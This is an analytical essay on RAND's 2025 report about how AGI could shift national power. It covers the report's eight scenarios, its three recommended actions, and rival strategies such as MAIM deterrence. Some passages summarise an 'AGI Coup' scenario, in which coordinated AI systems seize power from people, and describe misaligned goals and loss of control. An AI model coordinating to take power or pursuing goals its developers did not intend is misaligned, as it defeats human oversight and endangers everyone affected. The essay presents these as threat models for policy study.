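# Policy recommendations of the 2025 RAND report on AGI and national power, co-authored by Ivana Ke

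## The report, its authors and its eight futures

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Barry Pavel, Ivana Ke and colleagues, examines how very capable artificial intelligence might affect the balance of power between countries. The RAND Corporation, an American nonprofit that researches public policy and national security, published the report in July 2025. Its core is eight short fictional futures, each followed by an account of what would have to be true for it to come about. The report ends by discussing what U.S. policymakers might do.

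The authors write that they picked impacts that are "perhaps unlikely but significant", and that they "cannot overstate" how important it is to begin preparing now. These statements are compatible, since a small chance of disaster can justify preparing now. The authors say plainly that the futures are not forecasts, but a reader who remembers only the urgency will mistake them for forecasts. RAND repeated the call to prepare when it announced the report on July 8 in its newsletter *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025).

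### Who wrote it and who paid for it

The report has seven authors. Barry Pavel, the first author, was then vice president and director of RAND's National Security Research Division, with more than three decades in the field. RAND (2026) appointed Anu Narayanan to that job in May 2026, after she had served as acting director since February. Ivana Ke, the second author, was a research assistant working on defense innovation, AI and force development (deciding what kind of military to build). Her regional focus is China and Taiwan, and she has researched China's domestic politics, economy, military doctrine and influence abroad.

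Of the other five, Gregory Smith, a policy analyst with a law degree, studies competition with China and export controls (government limits on selling goods abroad, here mainly advanced chips and the machines that make them). Lea Sabbag works on risk and the built environment, Sophia Brown-Heidenreich on AI and foreign policy, Ashwin Acharya on risk assessment for AI systems, and Yusuf Mahmood, a law student at the time, on legal mechanisms for governing advanced AI. None of the seven lists a degree in computer science, which may partly explain why they went to outside AI experts for so much of their material. They signed the report jointly without marking who wrote what, so no claim in it can be attributed to Ke alone.

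Ke, Pavel, Smith and Sabbag had written about some of these issues before, with four other RAND researchers, in *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?*, a short paper from November 2023. They asked who would control AI in the near term and sketched four answers: lightly regulated U.S. companies, a U.S. government that takes over the industry, China after a surprise breakthrough, or an international consortium of governments and private bodies. They tried these out on technologists, policymakers and scholars, much as the 2025 team later did. The 2025 report keeps the question of control and adds the question of who gains power as a result.

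Gifts from RAND's supporters and RAND's operating income funded the report, which names no government client or individual donor. The work came out of RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, which sits outside the division Pavel ran. A newer center builds on that one, and RAND describes much of the newer center's research as self-initiated and donor-supported. In one large, publicly disclosed gift, Open Philanthropy, a funder that counts potential risks from advanced AI among its focus areas, gave RAND $6 million to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny, who allocated it to the Technology and Security Policy Center. Neither organization ties that gift to this report, though a skeptic could say that such backing gives the center a reason to take dramatic AI futures seriously.

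### The terms

The authors define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as powerful AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that far outperforms humans in every field. They hold the AGI definition loosely, noting in a footnote that researchers have offered several and that their own interest is in what "very capable AI or AGI" would do to geopolitics. This keeps the futures usable even if people never agree on whether AGI has arrived, but it leaves readers with no test for when one of them has begun. Only two of the eight futures explicitly involve superhuman systems.

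The report relies on others' forecasts for when AGI might arrive. It cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines could automate all human tasks by 2047. It also mentions the "intelligence explosion" that many in the industry expect, in which AI speeds up innovation so much that progress becomes self-reinforcing. The authors worry that a fast arrival would leave governments very little time to adapt.

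Alignment, a term from AI safety research, means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers train modern AI systems on data and feedback instead of writing out their behavior line by line, so a system can come out of training with a goal that only resembles the intended one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give an example in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research for governments. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The same kind of error would be harmful in a system that runs a power grid. Bengio, Clare and colleagues still class alignment as an open scientific problem.

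Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. This can happen through a revolt, but Bengio and colleagues distinguish a passive version, in which people rely on AI for so many important decisions that they gradually lose control. Pavel and colleagues allow for both.

### How the authors built the scenarios

The authors assume that AGI is possible and will be transformative. They cite evidence that existing AI already matters, such as a study in which AI tools raised productivity by 14 percent, but the scenarios are not based on that evidence. The approach draws on assumption-based planning, a RAND method that tests a plan by identifying the assumptions it depends on.

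They began with a literature review, searching Google Scholar for terms such as "geopolitics and AI" and "AI forecasting". They found the subject "highly undertheorized", so they added statements from industry, independent journalists and technologists. They drafted a first set of scenarios from this material and interviewed 26 people about them for about an hour each. They looked for prominent commentators on geopolitics, technology and AI, preferring those who had written about all three, and the group included former policymakers. The interviews were confidential, and the interviewers promised to destroy their notes after publication.

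The draft futures differed considerably from the eight published ones. The interview script grouped them by whether "governance wins" or "governance loses", and it listed five outcomes although it gave the number as four. In the two good outcomes, humanity either controls AGI and enjoys a new renaissance, or stops building it. In the three bad ones, AGI escapes governance, a single country or alliance monopolizes it, or nonstate groups use it to create conditions resembling the Middle Ages, but with better weapons. The interviewers asked which outcome was most likely, which was best, and what would follow if private companies led development or if the U.S. government nationalized it.

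The authors then used the interviewees' answers and further reading to rework the set into eight scenarios. The 26 interviewees judged the drafts but not the final versions. The authors publish themes from the interviews but not how many interviewees thought each draft likely, which would be useful to know.

That omission at least fits the report's purpose. The authors say they chose the most impactful outcomes and "tail risks", events with a low probability and very large effects. They quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who warned planners in 1962 that "what looks strange is thought improbable" and then gets no serious attention. This approach is reasonable for stress-testing a policy but poor for choosing between policies that help in different futures, because that choice depends on how likely the futures are, and the authors assign them no probabilities. Two of the eight futures favor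 the United States, but that does not mean a favorable outcome has a one-in-four chance.

### The grid

The report builds its eight futures from two questions. One is how centralized AGI is, meaning how few actors develop and own it. If AGI needs enormous computing power, only a few companies and states can afford it, but a breakthrough that cuts the cost would let many more develop it. Export controls on chips and rules about who may do AI research tend to reduce the number of actors. Owners who release their models tend to increase it, because a finished model is mostly software and easy to copy. Interviewees repeatedly raised this factor, and the authors also favored it because U.S. policy can change it.

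The other question is who gains power, which the report measures relative to each side's position before AGI. Interviewees disliked framing this as a contest that the United States wins or loses, so the report uses four end states: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development halts. It mentions a fifth, in which the United States and its adversaries both gain at everyone else's expense, but folds it into the first two, reasoning that such gains usually favor one side. That is reasonable for an American audience, though a reader in India or Brazil might want the fifth treated separately.

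| What AGI does to power | Many actors develop AGI | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthens the United States | Scenario 1, Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads: several countries build AGI, but the United States and its allies adopt it fastest and restrict rivals' access to chips. | Scenario 5, The New '90s: U.S. companies build AGI under direct government control, and other countries trail by more than a year. |
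| Strengthens U.S. adversaries | Scenario 2, Cold War 2: the United States and China build roughly equal AGI, and the United States loses its clear economic and military edge. | Scenario 6, Authoritarian Advantage: AGI turns out to suit centralized rule, and China gains influence while the United States struggles with unemployment and unrest. |
| Weakens both | Scenario 3, The Wild Frontier: AGI becomes cheap and spreads to companies, criminals and other groups that states cannot contain. | Scenario 7, The AGI Coup: companies rush AGI into use, and the systems work together to take power from people. |
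| Development halts | Scenario 4, The Corked Bottle: an AI accident leads to a treaty that restricts AGI, and the United States and China both skirt it. | Scenario 8, Mushroom Cloud Computing: China fears falling behind for good and takes radical steps, perhaps against Taiwan, that could lead to war. |

Some of the scenarios don't fit neatly into the grid. The report defines a halt as AGI development that stops before it can affect geopolitics, yet in The Corked Bottle AGI still shapes relations between the two great powers, which keep funding it and watch each other for signs of cheating. The AGI Coup sits in the one-actor column, though its story has several companies racing and many AGI systems coordinating. These mismatches don't ruin the scenarios, but an argument of the form "centralization leads to X" needs to be checked against the stories, because they contain more information than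 the labels.

The authors also acknowledge that the two questions overlap. If training gets cheaper, independent developers can build powerful AI, which makes U.S. dominance harder and protective policies less effective. Conversely, restricting chips changes how many actors there are. The authors therefore discuss how the two factors interact in each scenario.

The authors call Scenario 1 a logical place to start because it is close to what many policymakers and technologists hope for. They compare it to the internet, which the United States developed and shared with allies first. They write that the scenario depends on four conditions. The United States must keep leading in research and talent. Private firms must earn enough from AI to keep paying for its development, or the government must step in. Allies must cooperate on chips, because the United States does not control the supply chain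 alone. Finally, policymakers and developers must keep misuse and misaligned systems in check. The authors describe this last condition as a significant assumption that researchers are still debating.

They also write that they do not know whether being first is an advantage at all. A "fast follower", a country that copies the leader's advances soon after they appear, might get most of the benefits without the expense of leading, or it might lack the computing power to catch up. Much of scenario 1 depends on which is true.

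Scenario 1 and The New '90s, the other future that favors the United States, differ largely in whether AI helps attackers or defenders. In scenario 1, defense keeps pace with attack, and wide use of AGI makes society more resilient because everyone has the tools to fight off cyberattacks. In The New '90s, AI is much better at finding security holes than at fixing them, so the U.S. government takes direct control and decides against spreading the technology widely. The right degree of openness in these two futures depends on the balance between attack and defense, which policymakers cannot choose and may not know when they have to decide.

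### What the authors concede

The report lists its limits near the start. It does not claim to cover every future. Each scenario depends on specific assumptions, and all of them assume that AGI is possible and transformative. If these assumptions turn out false, the scenarios lose value. The report also acknowledges that its authors interviewed mainly AI experts, so the scenarios may give technical factors too much weight, and any blind spots the experts shared probably carried over into the scenarios' design.

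This last concession is serious because the emphasis on centralization came from the interviews, which also helped the authors choose the end states. Specialists in labor politics or China's domestic politics might have proposed different axes, such as how well a society copes with mass unemployment, which the authors treat as a secondary variable. Because the interviews were confidential, outsiders cannot check how many of the 26 interviewees were AI researchers and how many were people who study geopolitics.

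The authors also write that they offer no specific policy recommendations based on the scenarios' assumptions and mean only to show how policymakers might think about the problem, although their conclusion names three courses of action.

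## The three recommended actions and how the report was received

Seventeen pages after Pavel and colleagues disclaim "specific policy recommendations", their conclusion says that the implications for policymakers "are substantial" and lists three "specific potential actions":

- Invest in keeping the U.S. lead in AI research, development and talent recruitment. The authors call this "a foundational strategy across multiple favorable scenarios".
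- Build resilient alliances around shared principles for governing AGI. This "appears crucial" for scenarios in which U.S. interests are protected.
- Develop robust safety and alignment protocols. This "may be necessary regardless of the geopolitical path taken".

The two passages don't strictly contradict each other. The disclaimer covers the assumptions behind individual scenarios, while the three actions are drawn from all eight scenarios, and the authors never use the word "recommend" for them. Still, most people would call it a recommendation when a think tank tells policymakers that a strategy is foundational.

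The report uses its strongest word, "foundational", for leadership, but only in the two favorable scenarios. It says safety work "may be necessary", although that work applies on every path. A policymaker who ranked the actions by emphasis would put leadership first and safety last, and ranking them by how well they hold up in any future would reverse that order. The report doesn't explain why its emphasis differs from the actions' scope.

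The claim about alliances also applies fully to only one of the two favorable futures. In Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads, alliances are crucial because the United States cannot keep chips from its rivals without allied help. In The New '90s, they are close to optional because the authors assume a United States that is "far less reliant" on other countries.

The conclusion doesn't assign any of the actions to an agency or give a budget or deadline. The scenario discussions add some detail, mostly about leadership. The authors call there for sustained public and private investment and for policies that attract and keep foreign talent. They also cite figures showing that the government funds little of the lead. It spent $4.5 billion on AI in one year, while private investment was at least $25.2 billion over a recent 12-month period.

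### What the interviewees proposed

An appendix describes what the 26 interviewees thought should be done, which is separate from the authors' own recommendations. Some interviewees favored bringing AGI development into a single multilateral body, a "CERN for AI" named after the European physics laboratory that many countries run together. Others doubted that this could work and wanted the United States to seek permanent leadership with a group of trusted partners. Several proposed a partnership between governments and AI developers but disagreed about whether it should include U.S. rivals. The authors report a consensus only on the general need for new forms of AGI governance.

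The interviews support the three actions unevenly. Interviewees, including those who wanted a larger U.S. lead over China, had "mixed views" about which policies would increase it. Nearly all of them worried that society could not absorb the changes that even a well-aligned AGI would bring. The authors list economic and social disruption among their six critical factors, but none of the three actions addresses it. The interviews would have supported a fourth action, on employment and public resilience, better than they support the one on leadership.

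### How assumption-based planning works

Assumption-based planning, the method the authors drew on, gives a fair standard for judging their advice. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe how RAND developed the method for the U.S. Army. Army planners had been extrapolating from trends, which works badly when the future is very uncertain, as it was after the Soviet collapse. The newer method starts from an existing plan and has five steps:

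1. List the important assumptions. An assumption is important if its failure would force significant changes to the plan. In a draft Army doctrine, the RAND team found 23 assumptions, eight of them unstated. One was that U.S. long-range weapons would be effective, and the doctrine was in serious trouble without it. By contrast, an assumption that the Army would fight alongside other nations was not important in this sense, because the plan stayed the same either way.
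2. Find the vulnerable ones. An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could break it within the period the plan covers. To find such events, the team asked experts to imagine waking after 30 years asleep and to pose ten yes-or-no questions about the world. Their questions showed which changes they thought possible and relevant.
3. Define signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming more or less vulnerable. The oil company Shell was considering a costly gas platform that would pay off only if Europe kept limiting its purchases of Soviet gas. Its planners looked for signs of reform in Moscow and drew up a list of possible reformers that included Mikhail Gorbachev.
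4. Define shaping actions, which usually aim to keep an assumption true. An army with better technology than its enemies, for example, works to stop them from catching up.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organization for an assumption's failure. People planning a picnic can't prevent rain, but they can clear a space indoors. Shell hedged by cutting the platform's cost and by not overinvesting in new oil fields. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves at half the price of six months earlier.

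Hedging takes the most work. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to imagine that the assumption has already failed, work out how the organization would respond, and ask which parts of that response must begin now.

Pavel and colleagues do a version of the first two steps. They list assumptions behind imagined futures instead of behind a plan, and show how some could fail by reversing them from one scenario to the next. For instance, AGI is expensive in Cold War 2 and cheap in The Wild Frontier. But they set no planning period, so a reader can't tell which assumptions might fail within five years and which might last for thirty.

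The clearest omission is a list of signposts, since the authors say they used the method to "tease out important signposts". A few would have been easy to suggest. For example, a sharp fall in the cost of training a leading model would point toward The Wild Frontier, and an ally abandoning joint chip controls would make the coalition scenario less likely. One of the seven authors, Gregory Smith, also worked on a later project that does use signposts. In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, which it reported on in October 2025, participants play senior officials advising on the U.S. response to an AI crisis, and each crisis also serves as a signpost.

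The final two steps are shaping and hedging. The investment in leadership is clearly a shaping action, and it closely resembles the example of the army protecting its technology. The conclusion contains no real hedges, but the scenario discussions contain the beginnings of some, such as government funding in case private investment dries up and informal talks between American and Chinese experts outside government in case the rivalry hardens.

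Dewar and colleagues also applied the method to an Army wish list of modernization projects, ranked without regard to cost. They learned little because nobody had yet made the difficult choices that reveal what a plan assumes. Pavel and colleagues haven't made such choices for their three actions either. In their conclusion, they don't say what a policymaker should give up when staying ahead means testing less, or when allies want looser controls than Washington does.

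### Testing the actions against the eight futures

The table below checks the three actions against each scenario, which the authors don't do. Its judgments are based on the scenario descriptions but are not RAND's, and a reasonable person could fill in several cells differently.

| Scenario | Keep the U.S. lead | Build alliances on AGI governance | Develop safety and alignment protocols |
|---|---|---|---|
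| 1. Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Helps. The scenario depends on it. | Helps. Chip restrictions need allies. | Helps. The scenario assumes that developers can manage the risks. |
| 2. Cold War 2 | Mixed. It may prevent a Chinese lead, but it feeds the race. | Mixed. It strengthens one bloc without improving coordination with China. | Helps, though the rivalry leaves little room for common standards. |
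| 3. The Wild Frontier | Little help. Others catch up cheaply. | Some help, but criminals and other groups stay outside any agreement. | Some help, but reckless developers can ignore the protocols. |
| 4. The Corked Bottle | May hurt. Continued funding of AGI undermines the treaty. | Helps only if China takes part and inspections work. | Helps. Both powers lack good ways to test their systems. |
| 5. The New '90s | Helps. The scenario depends on it. | Optional. The United States can manage largely alone. | Helps. The scenario assumes successful alignment. |
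| 6. Authoritarian Advantage | Little help. China wins through adoption, not invention. | Helps. U.S. protectionism strains ties with allies. | Mixed. Obedient AI also serves autocrats. |
| 7. The AGI Coup | May hurt if it means moving faster. | Helps if allies agree to slow down together. | Essential. Failed safeguards cause the takeover. |
| 8. Mushroom Cloud Computing | May hurt. China's fear of a U.S. lead drives the crisis. | Mixed. Allies may deter China or add to its sense of encirclement. | Little direct help. |

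Leadership clearly helps in the two futures that assume it will succeed, but it could add to the danger in four of the others. The United States may still have reason to keep investing, because China might otherwise take the lead, and several of these futures would look worse to Washington if it did. Recruiting researchers is also less provocative than cutting off a rival's chips. The case for leadership therefore depends on how the United States pursues it, which the conclusion doesn't discuss.

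Of the three recommended actions, safety work holds up best, but techniques that make AI reliably serve its developer will also serve a bad developer. Authoritarian Advantage suggests that a loyal and truthful AGI could give a dictator the honest advice that frightened subordinates withhold.

Counting cells cannot determine which action should come first without probabilities for the futures. Someone who thinks the coalition scenario is far more likely than the rest could sensibly put leadership first.

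Investing in leadership mostly doesn't count as hedging under Dewar and colleagues' definition, because a hedge has to be useful when the plan fails and this investment is most useful when the plan works. It has some hedging value, since a country with many skilled researchers could move them to safety work in an emergency, but Pavel and colleagues don't argue for it on those grounds.

The case for urgent safety research is stronger than the words "may be necessary" suggest. Dewar and colleagues decide whether an action should begin now by asking how soon the assumption could fail, how much warning there would be, and how long the action takes to work. If AGI arrives as fast as Pavel and colleagues fear it might, officials may not have time to develop safety protocols after the warning.

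The authors' best reply is that they never set out to write a strategy. They close by hoping the report "provides a starting point for thinking" about how to navigate the uncertainties. Dewar and colleagues say planners using the authors' method may stop before the hedging step, and that doing so can be useful simply to get people thinking differently about uncertainty. The method also needs a mature plan to test, and Washington arguably had no comprehensive AGI strategy in mid-2025.

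This defends the scenarios well but the conclusion less well. Pavel and colleagues named three actions and ranked their importance, so they owed readers at least a rough test of them. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes a RAND method that uses computers to stress-test strategies across a very large number of possible futures. Pavel and colleagues cite RAND's work on this method when they explain why they included unlikely events. They could have done a crude version by hand with their eight scenarios.

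### Fuller strategies

Two later RAND papers go further toward a strategy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, put avoiding disaster ahead of winning. They argue that an all-out race is dangerous when each side believes the first to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They model their strategy on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare countermeasures against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. They do not propose slowing AI development, and they want to leave later leaders as many options as possible.

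According to an unsigned blog critique, nonewsisnotgoodnews' *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller say that the case for sprinting to AGI rests on five assumptions: the United States gets there first, the benefits come quickly, rivals don't attack preventively, the advantage lasts, and society copes. Each might be plausible, but the strategy needs all of them. If each had an independent 80 percent chance of holding, all five would hold only about a third of the time. The real chances are unknown and surely not independent, but the example shows why depending on all five makes the strategy fragile.

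The critique also says that Frelinger and Mueller propose a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI, which would watch for dangerous military uses of AI abroad. It makes two serious objections. First, if AI systems begin to improve themselves quickly, the leader may pull so far ahead that resilience won't keep the other side competitive. Second, Frelinger and Mueller doubt that governments can tell when a rival is close to AGI, yet they rely on intelligence agencies to spot dangerous applications in time. The first objection is harder to answer than the second, which may be manageable because a weapon being tested is probably easier to notice than a capable model on a private server.

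The Rideout strategy is much closer to hedging than the leadership investment is, because it prepares for a future in which the United States does not clearly win. It would probably help most in Cold War 2 and Mushroom Cloud Computing, where the danger comes from a frightened or aggressive rival. It offers less protection in The AGI Coup, where the danger begins inside the companies building AI.

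Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, take a broader approach, arguing that a national strategy must cover more than the technology. They note that the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan sets out short- and medium-term steps to preserve U.S. advantages in AI. They survey existing strategy documents, set out six archetypal strategies and finish with several "no-regret" steps, which make sense in any future scenario. Of the three actions that Pavel and colleagues recommend, only safety work comes close to that standard.

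A summary that ChatGPT wrote for Pascal's Chatbot Q&As lists the six strategies as technological leadership, faster adoption at home, control of global AI networks, domestic safety, shared benefits for Americans, and shared benefits for the world. A machine-written summary is weak evidence of a paper's contents, but if the list is accurate, Mazarr and Agachi treat leadership and safety as separate strategies with different goals, while Pavel and colleagues present them together without discussing how they might conflict. The list also includes adoption, which is how China gets ahead in Authoritarian Advantage.

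Other writers on AI strategy have also argued against relying on one forecast. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay that also uses eight possible worlds, begins by defining success as national security, broadly shared prosperity and democratic values. It points out that strategies focused on frontier innovation usually assume that breakthroughs build on one another and are hard to copy. If that is wrong, the investment could be wasted. Pavel and colleagues have similar doubts about the value of being first, but their advice on leadership doesn't reflect them. A July 2026 RAND paper argues for resilience on competitive grounds, because a country that handles AI accidents well may gain an advantage over its rivals as they become more common.

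### Reception

The report seems to have attracted little public attention. RAND promoted it in its newsletter, which Russ Roberts reposted on his geopolitics blog. The news site Devdiscourse summarized it, the Romanian site geopolitic.ro (2025) published a short notice that closely follows the newsletter's wording, and the Polish site koziej.pl listed it in a single line. There is no sign of a prominent newspaper review or a detailed published critique. Academic citations and private briefings are harder to trace, so the report may have had more influence than this coverage suggests.

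The report's scenarios spread more widely than its recommendations. The passage on geopolitic.ro describes Cold War 2, The New '90s and The Corked Bottle but mentions none of the three actions. People who learned of the report only from such notices or from RAND's newsletter would know that AGI might radically change world politics and that governments should act quickly, but not which actions the report recommended.

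Vague advice may be part of the reason. A journalist can much more easily retell a story about an AI accident that leads to a treaty than a sentence about resilient alliance structures, and a critic has little to attack in a proposal with no budget or agency. The blog critique of the Rideout strategy could argue about particular agencies and costs because Frelinger and Mueller had proposed something specific.

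Later work on the subject has not settled on a strategy. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) describe those debates as polarized and want to turn them toward developing concrete strategies. In August 2026, 13 months after RAND published the scenarios, the think tank CNAS wrote in *Superpowers and AGI* that AGI's effect on U.S.-China competition had still received "comparatively less rigorous attention".

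## Competition with China

China is central to five of the eight futures: Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads, Cold War 2, The New '90s, Authoritarian Advantage and Mushroom Cloud Computing. Pavel and colleagues list U.S.-China competition among their critical factors but don't mention China in any of their three recommended actions, so readers have to infer a China policy from the futures.

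### What each future assumes about China

In the coalition future, China also builds AGI but falls behind because the United States and its allies put AGI to use faster and limit China's supply of chips. The authors cite existing cooperation with Japan and South Korea on chip export controls as a model. This future therefore depends on allies whose commercial interests in China differ from those of the United States, and the authors acknowledge that a split among them would undermine it.

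In the Cold War 2 scenario, AGI stays so expensive that only large companies and states can build it. The United States and China each try to deny the other research and resources, but fail, and both end up with roughly equal systems. They then compete to lock other countries into their own AGI. Autonomous drones, ships and submarines add new ways for an accident near Taiwan or in the South China Sea to start a war. The authors count the scenario as a gain for China, which started from behind.

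In The New '90s, denial succeeds. China trails by more than a year in building AGI and by several years in using it. The authors suggest this may happen because export controls keep China from amassing enough computing power, tight security stops theft from U.S. labs, or Chinese engineers find no technical way around the shortage. They also assume that U.S. adversaries are too weak to challenge American leadership, which is a strong assumption because China has nuclear weapons.

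Chips matter much less in the Authoritarian Advantage scenario. China leads in commercial use of AGI, replaces low-skilled workers with robots, and gains influence in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East by offering surveillance technology and infrastructure. The scenario requires AGI to fix the inefficiencies of central control, while privacy laws and public consultation slow adoption in democracies. The authors recall that many Western thinkers feared Soviet planning would outperform markets, but acknowledge that those fears proved unfounded. The precedent is therefore at least as good a reason to doubt the scenario as to believe it.

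Mushroom Cloud Computing begins with a growing U.S. lead. Chinese leaders see American progress in AI, a changing U.S. military and the loss of access to advanced chips, and conclude that China may fall behind permanently. The authors compare them to Japan's leaders in 1941, who faced sanctions and encirclement and preferred war to decline. China might then try harder to take control of Taiwan, the leading producer of advanced chips, "including by threatening military action". The authors describe a conflict that could spiral out of control, but they don't narrate a war.

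The RAND report notes that China, unlike prewar Japan, has nuclear weapons and close ties to the world economy, which might restrain it. These restraints could fail if China's leaders believed that AGI would permanently settle the balance of power, even if AGI turned out to be much less decisive.

Oddly, the authors file this future under "halted" development, which is supposed to have "no impact on geopolitics". They describe such outcomes as off-ramps, in which the risks seem so great that nobody pursues AGI to maturity. But they never say that anyone stops in this future. Perhaps a war over Taiwan would cut off the supply of chips. Anyone reading only the grid could mistake a confrontation between nuclear powers for a pause in research.

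### The conflict in the advice

The New '90s and Mushroom Cloud Computing scenarios look almost the same from Washington's side. In both, the United States pulls ahead and restricts China's access to chips. China is too weak to respond in The New '90s, but in Mushroom Cloud Computing it acts before it reaches that point. A lead takes time to grow, so the United States would probably have to pass through the conditions for Mushroom Cloud Computing to reach The New '90s. The authors don't make this connection, although it is their scenarios' most important implication for the advice to stay ahead.

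Export controls raise the same difficulty. They make both of these futures more likely if they work. If they fail, the authors expect AGI to spread among many actors, which "would probably avoid" the Taiwan crisis while creating other threats. Officials therefore can't judge the controls only by how well they slow China.

The authors write that policy must balance technological competition with strategic stability, but they don't explain how. To make this recommendation usable, they might have specified which chips the United States would keep selling, or what it would offer China as the gap widened.

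The report's discussion of the Cold War 2 scenario includes two modest proposals. The first is more transparency about AGI development, so that the United States and China don't misread each other. The second is Track Two diplomacy, meaning talks between experts who don't represent their governments, which according to the report has calmed past rivalries. Both require few resources and are worth doing, but they mainly address misunderstanding. In the Mushroom Cloud Computing scenario, China may understand its position quite well, and more transparency could confirm how far behind it is.

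Within a month, other RAND researchers went further in supporting cooperation. In a paper summarized in August in RAND's *Reducing AI Risks* (2025), they argued that some cooperation would probably leave both countries better able to avoid bad outcomes. They warned that it would not happen by itself and called for "a deliberate and carefully calibrated diplomatic effort", starting immediately.

### What changed after 2023

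In their 2023 paper, Pavel and colleagues were more skeptical about denial, writing that "strategies aimed solely at denial will not work", that computing power was widely available, and that hardware controls would not be enough in the long run. They wanted governments to concentrate on resilience, which means limiting the harm AI does once it has spread. They were writing about AI dangers in general, not only about selling chips to China, so the 2025 report doesn't flatly contradict them. But the report treats export controls as a policy that could determine how many actors build AGI, and it doesn't explain why controls now looked more promising. It does reflect the earlier doubts by including scenarios in which controls fail.

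The 2025 report's example of such a lever, the AI diffusion rule, was also out of date. The rule was a January 2025 regulation limiting exports of advanced chips. The Commerce Department announced in May that it was rescinding the rule, two months before RAND published the report.

The experts consulted in 2023 thought China "highly unlikely" to produce a major new advance in AI, because the United States was better at supporting private innovation. In 2025, virtually all the interviewees ranked China second, citing its many AI developers, large technology companies and state support. Both groups could be right, because a country can be a close second without inventing much. The 2023 experts also thought China might do better than the United States at building existing AI into its workplaces and weapons, an idea that reappears in Authoritarian Advantage.

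### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start from the fear behind Mushroom Cloud Computing and try to base a stable order on it. A country that races toward an AI capable of dominating the others will either lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and have its rivals at its mercy. The rivals can't accept either result, so they will sabotage the project first, and a country that expects this has little reason to race. Hendrycks and his coauthors call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

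They describe possible attacks in order of escalation, starting with spying and then covert sabotage, such as hackers quietly degrading a training run. Next come open cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply, then missile strikes, and finally wider hostilities. They argue that defense is impractical because burying a data center would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in. They therefore believe that MAIM already describes the great powers' situation.

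They also think countries should maintain it by making clear which actions would provoke which responses, building large data centers far from cities, and agreeing not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses in 1972. Inspections would help countries tell a dangerous project from a consumer chatbot.

Hendrycks and his coauthors agree with the RAND report on some points, including the value of attracting foreign AI scientists, but disagree about dominance. They reject a U.S. "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence because China could see the facility by satellite and would not wait for the project to succeed. By that reasoning, The New '90s would be unlikely to stay peaceful. Like RAND, they want tight control of AI chips, but mainly to keep them from terrorists and small pariah states.

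MAIM has several weak points. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists premises that MAIM depends on, including that China would actually carry out sabotage and that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. A president might well retaliate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as promising but warns of military escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a post in RAND's AGI newsletter, describes MAIM as a hyperactive version of nuclear deterrence, with a "relentless danger of preemptive action".

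That last objection is the most serious. Nuclear deterrence mostly relies on punishing an attack that everyone can see, while MAIM requires a government to judge how close a foreign training project is to success and to act before it succeeds. A mistaken judgment could start the war that MAIM is meant to prevent. The threat of sabotage is a good reason for both countries to negotiate inspections, but it would be a poor substitute for them.

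The political scientist Sarah Kreps disagrees that racing is destabilizing and argues that faster AGI development could improve strategic stability. Her argument appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a Perry World House collection commissioned jointly with RAND.

### Managed rivalry

CNAS takes a middle position in its August 2026 report. It expects constant tension between rivalry and the need for coordination, and it advises officials to manage that tension instead of choosing one side. Its recommendations are more concrete than those of Pavel and colleagues. CNAS recommends that the United States keep its technology from helping China's AI development, and also open diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI. The United States should track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems, and run an exercise on when and how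 it might stop China from developing AGI. If China develops AGI first, the United States should be ready to reverse engineer or steal the technology.

Some of these steps work against each other. Chinese officials who learned of American plans to stop their AGI program would have reason to distrust the diplomatic channel and hide the program better. Still, CNAS names both kinds of steps, so others can debate the mix. Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy would avoid some of the problem by concentrating on surviving a crisis.

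CNAS also questions two ideas behind the war scenario. The first is that AGI automatically brings dominance. A country would still have to turn AGI into wealth, military strength or influence at a reasonable cost, which might not always work. The second is that China is racing for AGI. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's. If so, Chinese leaders may be less likely to panic over an American lead in AGI specifically, though losing access to chips would still hurt them. CNAS adds that AGI might arrive gradually and be hard to observe, which would hinder any policy that requires a timely response, including MAIM.

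### When cooperation becomes rational

Two RAND papers use game theory to study when two countries would stop racing to develop AGI. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models each country as choosing between a steady pace and a faster one that gives less attention to safety. In the model, exactly one country develops AGI. The first mover earns a larger reward, but a rushed AGI carries greater risks.

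In an example with invented numbers, arriving first is worth 10 points and arriving second is worth 2. Each country has an even chance of arriving first if both move at the same speed, but if only one races, it has an 80 percent chance. Both countries also suffer some harm if the winner rushed. The table gives each country's expected score.

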